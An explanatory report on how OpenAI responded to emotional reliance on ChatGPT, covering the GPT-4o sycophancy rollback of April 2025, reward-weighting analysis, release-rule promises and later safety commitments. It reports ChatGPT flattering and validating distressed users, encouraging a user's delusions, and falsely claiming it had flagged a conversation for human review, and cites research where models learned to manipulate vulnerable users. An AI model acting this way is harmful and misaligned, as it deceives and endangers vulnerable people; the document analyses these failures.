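# How OpenAI changed its handling of emotional reliance on ChatGPT after the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

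## ChatGPT, GPT-4o and what was known about emotional reliance before April 2025

Emotional reliance is OpenAI's term for unhealthy dependence on, or attachment to, ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. OpenAI later defined dependence as unhealthy when it comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and over the next six months it promised a series of changes to how ChatGPT responds to people who are attached to it or in distress. OpenAI staff had already described the risk of emotional reliance in an August 2024 safety report, and in March 2025 they published two studies of it with the MIT Media Lab.

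### How OpenAI trains and tests a chat model

OpenAI changes the model that writes ChatGPT's answers from time to time. In May 2024 it added GPT-4o, which took in text, sound, images and video and could answer in text, sound or images. Speech was the main novelty. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model responded to spoken remarks in 320 milliseconds on average, about as long as a person takes.

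A model like GPT-4o is first pre-trained on an enormous quantity of text, which it learns to predict. This gives it a lot of knowledge but no settled manner of talking to people. It gets that manner from post-training, which OpenAI describes as two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or earlier models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a reward signal scores each one, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The model therefore learns whatever the scores favour, even if nobody intended it. OpenAI combines reward signals from several sources and has to decide how much weight to give each. One possible source is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users click under an answer. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI later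 blamed the flattery of April 2025 on giving those clicks too much weight.

In GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. The name "GPT-4o" therefore covers a series of somewhat different models, and a finding about the GPT-4o of autumn 2024 may not hold for the version people used in spring 2025.

Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test the model on a prepared set of conversations. It also runs A/B tests, in which it gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of other users. OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with a model release. It also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Outsiders can compare a model's answers with this description.

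### The warning in the system card

The worry is older than ChatGPT. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) lists it as an "anticipated risk". It reasons that because people associate conversation with other people, a conversational system can lead users to credit it with empathy and a stable identity, and they may then trust it more than they should. This can happen even when users know they are talking to a machine, because people still give more social responses to a more human-like chatbot.

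Some evidence had also come from Replika, an AI companion app. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Laestadius and colleagues, which found patterns of emotional dependence in 582 posts about mental health from a Replika forum on Reddit. But it was not obvious that people would also become emotionally dependent on a general assistant they used for practical tasks.

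The GPT-4o system card of August 2024 has a section headed "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance" (anthropomorphization means attributing human traits to something that isn't human). OpenAI wrote that during early testing, some users spoke to the model in ways that might indicate a bond, such as "This is our last day together." The company thought these instances seemed benign but wanted to know how such effects develop over longer periods. It said the model could provide company for lonely people but might harm healthy relationships. It also wrote that the same features, completing tasks and remembering details about the user, create both "a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence".

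The section includes no test for emotional reliance. For other risks in the same card, OpenAI described a countermeasure and gave a score. For example, the share of cases in which GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. OpenAI discussed emotional reliance in a separate part on societal impacts, where it gave no countermeasure or score and said only that it intended to "further study the potential for emotional reliance". The concern was also mostly about sound. OpenAI expected a human-like voice to heighten the risk and gave text much less attention.

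*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, and found much the same profile of behaviours in all four. Relationship-building behaviours were the most common, and more than half of each model's messages validated the user.

### What OpenAI and MIT found on the platform

The two institutions announced the further study, a pair of linked papers, on 21 March 2025 in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Staff from both institutions worked on both papers, so neither paper is independent of OpenAI, though nobody outside the company could have accessed the data.

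*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) deals mainly with real use of ChatGPT, which had over 400 million weekly users at the time. To avoid having people read private conversations, the researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each of which used a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the user seeks support, whether the assistant uses a pet name, or whether the exchange hints at dependence. They ran these on more than 3 million English conversations. The sample came from users of Advanced Voice Mode, the spoken version of GPT-4o, and leaned heavily towards "power users", people who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. The researchers compared them with randomly chosen voice users.

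Even among about 6,000 heavy users, the majority triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. The signs of emotion were concentrated in the tenth of users who triggered the classifiers most, and for a small number of people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Similarly, in a survey with 4,076 replies, only a minority of either group regarded ChatGPT as a friend. Those who did also triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real.

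Phang and colleagues acknowledge that these findings don't establish causation. Over the months of the study, some heavy users became more emotional in their conversations and others less, and the researchers could not tell whether the model or something in the users' lives was responsible. The figures also can't be used to calculate a rate for ChatGPT as a whole, because the sample consists of voice users, most of them extreme ones. Even a very small share of users can be many people, since 0.1 percent of 400 million is 400,000.

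Phang and colleagues warned that effects on such a small group may not be noticeable in averages across the whole platform. A/B tests usually compare averages across many users, so an update could harm a small group and still come out ahead because it pleased most people. The same paper, which OpenAI researchers published weeks before the April update, also discusses "social reward hacking", in which a model exploits social cues to raise its ratings from users. Its first example is sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests.

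### What the four-week trial found

The same team ran a randomised trial to test for causes, reported in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of nine groups. Each group combined one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral and professional voice, or a warmer and more engaging voice) with one of three tasks: talking about anything, about a set personal topic such as what one is most grateful for, or about a set impersonal topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning excessive and compulsive use with harmful results.

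The table gives the regression coefficients for three of these outcomes at the end of the trial. A negative coefficient means less loneliness, dependence or problematic use.

| Outcome | Neutral voice, against text | Engaging voice, against text | Personal topics, against open-ended | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
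| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

Only the version of ChatGPT and the task were assigned at random, so only the first three columns of numbers can provide evidence of cause and effect. Contrary to expectation, people who talked to either the engaging or the neutral voice ended up slightly less dependent than people who typed. The differences were about a tenth of a point at most on a scale from 1 to 5, and they shrank among people who used the chatbot longer each day. Longer use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than longer use of text.

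Even these columns need some caution. Fang and colleagues compared people at equal daily usage, but the version of ChatGPT affected how long people used it, which was 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Controlling for something the treatment affects can distort a randomised comparison. More than three in five recruits also dropped out, and Phang and colleagues mention that people in the voice groups could still type. The trial does not seem to support the idea that, for the same amount of use, a warm voice makes people more dependent than text does.

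On the platform, by contrast, voice conversations triggered most of the emotional classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations. Phang and colleagues attribute the contradiction to self-selection, because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. In the trial, where participants could not choose between text and voice, text conversations contained more emotion and self-disclosure than conversations with either voice. The model's text replies were also the most supportive. On average, 47% of them showed empathy, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. Fang and colleagues suggest that this emotional intensity could increase reliance, though that part of their analysis was exploratory. If they are right, the system card focused too narrowly on sound.

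The last column shows the result most people remember, which is a correlation because participants chose how long to use ChatGPT each day. Those who used it more were lonelier at the end, more dependent and more prone to problematic use, and they socialised less (−0.05). People who had little company at the start tended to use the chatbot more, so isolation may lead to heavy use as well as follow from it. The correlation between total use and a decline in socialising was also modest, at −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between participants. Trust in the chatbot and earlier use of companion apps were also correlated with higher dependence, but the trial cannot show why.

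The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness over the four weeks could be seasonal. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, hardly more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. After the first week, the mean score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. The trial therefore included no one who talks to ChatGPT for hours every evening, which is the kind of use that worries people.

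The link between long daily use and dependence was stronger for participants who had impersonal conversations than for those who talked about whatever they liked. Fang and colleagues wonder whether heavy users in the first group had come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and problem-solving. A detector that looks for affectionate language would probably miss these users.

### Attachment, dependence and addiction

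Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as attachment. In a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues conclude that existing studies show neither true attachment to AI nor a distinct behavioural addiction. Dolan (2026) explains their standard in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them for comfort in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Fondness and frequent use are not enough. Tests for addiction include loss of control, a habit that crowds out the rest of life, and persistence despite harm.

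By that standard, the OpenAI and MIT trial does not establish attachment either. Its dependence scale measures distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, which are a good part of the theory's criteria, but it measures little about whether the chatbot serves as a secure base. The reviewers' complaint about loose vocabulary is also fair. One study reviewed in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* defines addiction to generative AI as an excessive attachment that people find difficult to stop, which conflates addiction with attachment.

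However, the review covers only 12 original studies, two of them not yet peer-reviewed, and does not claim to be exhaustive. Dolan reports that the records of the original search had been lost and that the reviewers had to check their sources again in a second phase. The 12 studies did not demonstrate attachment, but this may be due as much to how researchers measured it as to the users themselves. By contrast, Karen Shen and colleagues at the University of British Columbia believe they have made a strong case that AI addiction exists, according to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* They compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction, such as conflict and relapse. The posts came from people who already called themselves addicted or feared they were, so the study can describe such cases but not measure how common they are.

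The clinical question was perhaps less pressing for OpenAI, which would have reason to care if a person let friendships lapse in favour of ChatGPT, even if that person met no criteria for a disorder. But to count such people, or to train a model to respond to them differently, OpenAI needed to distinguish ordinary from unhealthy use. The March 2025 papers did not make that distinction. They reported how often emotional cues occurred and how questionnaire scores changed, but did not establish how many ChatGPT users were emotionally reliant on it.

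## The April 2025 update, its rollback and the new release rules

OpenAI began rolling out the flattering update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025, about five weeks after it announced its studies with MIT, and finished the next day. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, so users who had not chosen another model got the new version automatically. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* begins with changes to when the model saves memories about a user and improvements in solving science and mathematics problems.

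By the weekend users were posting the model's replies on X and Reddit. In one, ChatGPT called a user's plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" "genius" and, according to the title of the user's Reddit post, advised putting $30,000 into it. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced the reply on his blog. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes a more serious case, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

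Some of these users were probably testing how far the model would go, so the screenshots can't show how often someone in real distress got such an answer. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two posts about the episode, that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It named emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns this raised.

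OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, which is a quick fix because it needs no retraining. Willison compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after. The old one included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) reported that Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the original system message had "unintended behavior effects". The "vibe" line briefly looked like the whole explanation, but OpenAI later confirmed that it was not the cause, according to Willison.

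The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation on Tuesday 29 April and a longer one on Friday 2 May.

The rollback restored a version of GPT-4o that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already criticised. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that staff called the withdrawn version HH and its replacement GG. GG dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained on X were too sycophantic. OpenAI restored it anyway because an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company described the restored model as more balanced, and it presumably was more balanced than HH. The rollback removed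 the most extreme version but left hundreds of millions of people using GG.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

In the first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to the second post, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One was an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

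An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the model can give either a frank reply or a flattering one. The frank reply scores 0.4 higher on the primary signal, and the flattering reply scores 0.6 higher on thumbs data. If thumbs data have a share *w* of the total weight, the flattering reply's overall lead is 0.6*w* − 0.4(1 − *w*) = *w* − 0.4. The frank reply therefore wins as long as thumbs data have less than 40% of the weight. Above 40% the flattering reply wins, even if the primary signal still has more than half of the weight and its scores haven't changed.

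A small lead can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning in which training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β stands for how hard the training pushes. If the model in the toy example starts by giving each reply half the time, and β is 10, the outcome depends on the weight like this:

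| Weight on thumbs data | Lead of the flattering reply | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.2 | 12% |
| 30% | −0.1 | 27% |
| 40% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | +0.1 | 73% |
| 60% | +0.2 | 88% |

Raising the weight from 30% to 50% increases how often the model flatters users from about a quarter of the time to about three quarters, even though users' preferences haven't changed.

The same arithmetic shows how changes that pass individually can fail in combination. If thumbs data starts with 20% of the weight, the frank reply leads by 0.20. Raising the weight to 35% would cut that lead to 0.05, while a different change that favours flattery by 0.08 would, on its own, cut it to 0.12. With both changes, the flattering reply would lead by 0.03.

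OpenAI has not published the real weights or scores, so nobody outside the company can check whether this is what happened. The company called its account an "early assessment" and wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". The mechanism is plausible. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when training optimizes only weakly for reward, a model agrees more with users' false beliefs if replies that agree earn a higher average reward than replies that correct them. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

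The evidence that people reward flattery is less clear than the episode suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large datasets in which people had chosen between replies. People chose the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

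However, the dataset that most resembles ChatGPT's feedback is less reassuring. It comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. When users there made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference rose to 23.4 points. An example would be someone who is wrong about a family quarrel and wants to be told they are right. In the third dataset, which used annotators recruited in five countries for a study of their values, the difference for such claims was slightly negative. A general preference for flattery therefore seems too simple an explanation. But ordinary users may well reward flattery when they vote on replies to personal questions, and ChatGPT collects similar votes.

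The evidence that memory contributed is weaker. OpenAI wrote that stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The later experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues give some reason to suspect a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. However, the users were synthetic, and a profile pasted into a test differs somewhat from ChatGPT's memory.

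It is also unclear how new the training on user feedback was. In the second post, OpenAI described the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an addition, and Willison was surprised that the company had apparently not trained on it before. But in the first post, OpenAI described such data as a normal part of how it teaches its models. A Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reproduced in Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025), traces the use of feedback to GPT-4o's beginnings. According to people who worked on the model, OpenAI had trained it on the choices users made when ChatGPT showed them two replies side by side, which happened millions of times a day. Early versions with a lot of this training hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected with voters on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena).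 Engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

If the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI had been training on what users liked for about a year, and the April update took that approach further. The use of thumbs clicks may have been new. The earlier training would also help to explain why Altman already found GG too sycophantic.

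### The decision to launch

OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the update before release. Its offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good, as did A/B tests with a small number of users. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users who want the model to cause direct harm, and flattery doesn't involve such users. They also covered some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off.

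No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, a model's habit of reflecting a user's tone and views, but the company wrote that this work was not yet part of deployment. The Model Spec already included a rule against flattery, and OpenAI could in principle have tested whether the model followed it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

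OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, despite the unease of a few experts. A week later, it said the decision had been "the wrong call".

The New York Times reported, citing four employees, that users in the A/B test preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees recalled that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

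This is hard to reconcile with the post of 2 May, in which OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion never entered the formal test results. But a team that creates a channel about sycophancy has a more specific worry than a feeling that something is off. Many of the newspaper's sources spoke anonymously, and the article does not identify who made the final decision, which Georgetown Law had listed as an open question in July 2025.

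The A/B test was also a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI looked at thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and it had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of their interests would do well on all three measures, so the test could not distinguish it from a model that had improved.

Test users liked a model that others mocked within days. In Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper guesses that a flattering answer wins a single comparison but becomes unbearable when every answer flatters. This explanation fits OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. It fits less well with the report that test users returned more often, since people who were fed up would probably have returned less. Perhaps most users were content and a vocal minority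 complained. If so, OpenAI caught the problem mainly because the flattery was crude enough to be embarrassing, and a subtler version might have stayed in place.

Emotional reliance is an even harder case, because the people affected may be few and may like what is happening to them. Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) showed the danger by training language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Simulated users are much simpler than real ones, and nothing indicates that HH singled anyone out. But an A/B test that reports averages would be unlikely to catch a model that singled out a few users.

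### What OpenAI promised to change

On 29 April, OpenAI promised to steer its training and system prompts away from sycophancy, build more guardrails for honesty, let more users test models before release, expand its evaluations and offer a choice of personalities. Most of these promises were general. On 2 May it made promises about how it decides whether to release a model, some of which are specific enough to check.

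| Promise of 2 May 2025 | What would show that OpenAI kept it |
|---|---|
| Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch | A launch that OpenAI delayed or cancelled over behaviour despite good A/B results |
| Add sycophancy evaluations to the release process | Sycophancy scores for each new model |
| Give expert spot checks more weight | A record of testers' objections and the response to them |
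| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches | A public alpha test of a personality update |
| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | Release notes that appear with the update and list its faults |

The most important promise is the first, in which OpenAI committed to blocking launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This addresses the failure in April, when OpenAI had the qualitative signal but no rule that required anyone to act on it. It also matters for emotional reliance, because OpenAI could not yet measure that well and a rule requiring a precise score would have been useless for some time.

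But OpenAI's promise set no threshold and gave no named person or team a veto. The managers who weighed the testers' unease against the A/B results in April could do the same again and sincerely conclude that the unease was too slight. Outsiders would not normally hear about a blocked launch, so they can't tell from a lack of news whether the rule is working well or has never been used. Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. Later model releases provide a better test of the promise because OpenAI began publishing scores for emotional reliance with them.

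The promise about communication is easier to check, and OpenAI has kept it only in part. Its release notes record some small changes, such as a 12 May 2025 adjustment to GPT-4o's instructions for generating images. An entry on voice mode from 7 June 2025 lists known limitations, including odd variations in tone and occasional sounds resembling background music. But on 6 June, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of another model, o4-mini, that it had deployed less than a week earlier, after its monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags. The notes record the withdrawal of that version but not its release.

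On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time and accidentally reduced one setting, which it disclosed in a release note dated 4 February. Its release notes also describe five updates to the style or personality of ChatGPT's faster models between January and May 2026, but list no known limitations for any of them. Of the later updates, these five most resemble the April 2025 update, and OpenAI had counted the lack of detail in that update's release notes among its mistakes.

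### Why thumbs data stayed in the training

OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward. This is the most serious criticism of its response, because almost all the new rules apply after training. They make it more likely that someone will notice a sycophantic model, but they leave in place the incentive that helped produce one. OpenAI came closest to a promise about the reward itself in the first post, where it wrote that it was revising its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

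Long-term satisfaction would probably be a better target than a click, because people who enjoy a compliment today may resent it after a month, or after a bad decision. But it could be the wrong target for emotional reliance. Someone who has let friendships lapse in favour of ChatGPT may be very satisfied with it and come back every evening for a year, and would then count as a success on this measure.

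OpenAI gave reasons for keeping user feedback. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the company argued that real use reveals problems its evaluations miss. It builds its models for users and regards their feedback as critical to its decisions. It also said that 500 million people across every culture used ChatGPT each week, and that no single default personality could suit them all. A few dozen expert testers could hardly represent so many people. In December 2025 a spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances feedback with expert review, safety systems and testing, which lets it make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. The company also told the newspaper that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence. That same month Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals" as part of a push for growth.

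These reasons have some force. In the preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, much of the reward for agreement went to replies that agreed with users who were right, so a company that discarded such data would lose useful information. Removing human feedback also wouldn't guarantee a frank model. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model using automated graders rather than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the grading instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. The effect was modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it.

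OpenAI could have used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to evaluate models but not to train them. This would have reduced the pressure towards flattery without removing it. Shapira and colleagues show that picking the highest-scoring of several replies also amplifies the traits that score well, even with no further training. Something similar can happen when a company picks between models. OpenAI's engineers made many candidates for the April update, chose a handful based on intelligence and safety, and let users try them. One candidate, HH, stood out because users preferred it.

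## What prompted each commitment between May and October 2025

The April rollback was probably one of several influences on OpenAI's later promises. OpenAI wrote in a 2 May post that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. Over the next six months, bereaved families, journalists, regulators and legislators also put pressure on the company, and some of the relevant research was older than the rollback.

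| Date (2025) | Outside event | OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May | | New rules for releasing models |
| 13 June | The New York Times reports on users whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged | |
| 4 August | | Break reminders; plan for an expert advisory group |
| 7 August | | GPT-5 becomes the default model |
| 8 August | The New York Times profiles Allan Brooks | |
| 18 August | The New York Times publishes an essay by Sophie Rottenberg's mother | |
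| 25 August | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies about children's safety | |
| 26 August | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | *Helping people when they need it most* |
| Late August | The Wall Street Journal reports a murder-suicide by a ChatGPT user | |
| 2 September | | 120-day plan, with parental controls and rerouting of sensitive conversations |
| 5 September | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI | |
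| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into companion chatbots | |
| 16 September | Adam Raine's father testifies in the US Senate | Plan to estimate users' ages |
| 29 September | | Parental controls launch |
| 13 October | California's governor signs SB 243, a law on companion chatbots | |
| 14 October | | Members of the expert council |
| 27 October | | Estimates of emotional reliance, a retrained default model and a new safety test |

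Most of the outside events concerned suicide, delusions or children, and nobody was suing OpenAI over emotional reliance alone. Such reliance overlaps with all of these but can develop without any crisis.

### The cases behind the headlines

Two of the deaths that drew the most attention came before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide in early February 2025, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry on Rottenberg's laptop. ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line, but her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people, which is close to what OpenAI means by emotional reliance. The family chose not to sue.

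Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, the GPT-4o version it later withdrew. HH therefore can't have contributed to either death.

In May, after the rollback, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of the episode, which lasted nearly a month (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). OpenAI had already withdrawn HH, so this kind of behaviour didn't depend on that version.

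Brooks tried to warn OpenAI. ChatGPT told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to the support team about "psychological harm", and the team replied with instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. Two more rounds of emails were no more helpful. This is only one user's experience, but it suggests that a complaint could easily fail to reach anyone who set policy.

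OpenAI's leaders had other warnings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, before the rollback, Altman and others received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had, and Altman asked some of his staff to look into it. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so by May the company had some means of detecting such conversations.

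### The post of 26 August

OpenAI published its fullest account of these problems, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), on the day the Raines sued. The post refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming the family. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update but felt it should do so sooner. A post this detailed probably took more than a day to prepare, and OpenAI may have known the suit was coming, since reporters normally ask a company for comment before they publish.

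Much of the post describes existing safeguards. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. ChatGPT directed people who expressed suicidal intent to crisis lines, and classifiers blocked some replies that broke the rules. OpenAI admitted that these classifiers sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and let through content they should have blocked.

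OpenAI also admitted that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later.

The post doesn't explain why this happens. One likely reason is that a chat model bases each reply on the conversation so far. After hundreds of pages, most of that text is the user's ideas and the model's own earlier agreement, which may outweigh habits the model learned mainly from short examples.

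Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards didn't weaken. Suppose, for illustration, that each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going badly wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such reply is then about 2% after 20 replies and 86% after 2,000. The second figure would be higher if the failure rate also rose during the conversation. People who are attached to ChatGPT are likely to be among those who talk to it longest, so a test on short conversations would understate their risk.

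Fixing this would not be enough to prevent emotional reliance, because someone can become dependent over months of separate conversations in which no single reply breaks a rule. OpenAI said it was researching how to keep ChatGPT's behaviour consistent across conversations, but its example was a user who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another.

In the post, OpenAI listed emotional reliance, mental health emergencies and sycophancy as separate areas it was already working to improve. It reported that GPT-5 gave undesirable responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. It also reported "meaningful improvements" with GPT-5 in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, but gave no figure. GPT-5 came out almost three weeks before the suit, so the lawsuit can't have started that work.

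### What the dates can and cannot explain

The rollback was probably one of several causes, and not the main one for most of the later commitments. Research gave OpenAI ways to detect emotional reliance, and the rollback gave it a reason to treat a model's personality as a safety matter. Legal and political pressure seems to have had the most influence on when OpenAI made its announcements and how much it focused on teenagers and people in acute crisis.

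Dates alone can't establish what prompted each commitment. They can rule out an event that came after an announcement, but OpenAI could also have acted because it expected a lawsuit or a new law, and it had reason to expect both. Character.AI had faced the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company since October 2024, and California's legislature had had SB 243 before it since January 2025. It is also hard to tell from an announcement's date when the work began.

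**Break reminders and the expert council.** OpenAI announced the reminders and the plan for an advisory group on 4 August, three weeks before the Raine suit and five weeks before the FTC inquiry, so neither can have prompted them directly. In the same post it mentioned the overly agreeable April update and admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Apart from the post of 2 May, this is the best evidence that the rollback influenced OpenAI's commitments. But newspapers had been reporting on delusions for weeks, and the dates don't distinguish the influence of that coverage from the rollback's. OpenAI named the council's members a day after the governor signed SB 243, but it had promised the group ten weeks earlier, so the law is very unlikely to have prompted the announcement.

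Legal pressure is the most convincing explanation for OpenAI's commitments on parental controls and trusted contacts. On 26 August OpenAI promised parental controls "soon" and said it was exploring ways for users to name a trusted contact. A week later it committed to letting parents link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts within a month. OpenAI said in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* that its work on distress was already under way, which may be true and is consistent with the dates. However, Character.AI, which families had also blamed for teenagers' suicides, had introduced similar controls in March, and it is hard to see how the sycophancy rollback would have led OpenAI to link family accounts.

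**Rerouting sensitive conversations.** In its 2 September plan, OpenAI said it was beginning to send some conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently. This looks like a response to the weakness it had admitted a week earlier. OpenAI had probably started the engineering before then, since a week is very little time to design and test such a system, but the lawsuit may well have brought the announcement forward.

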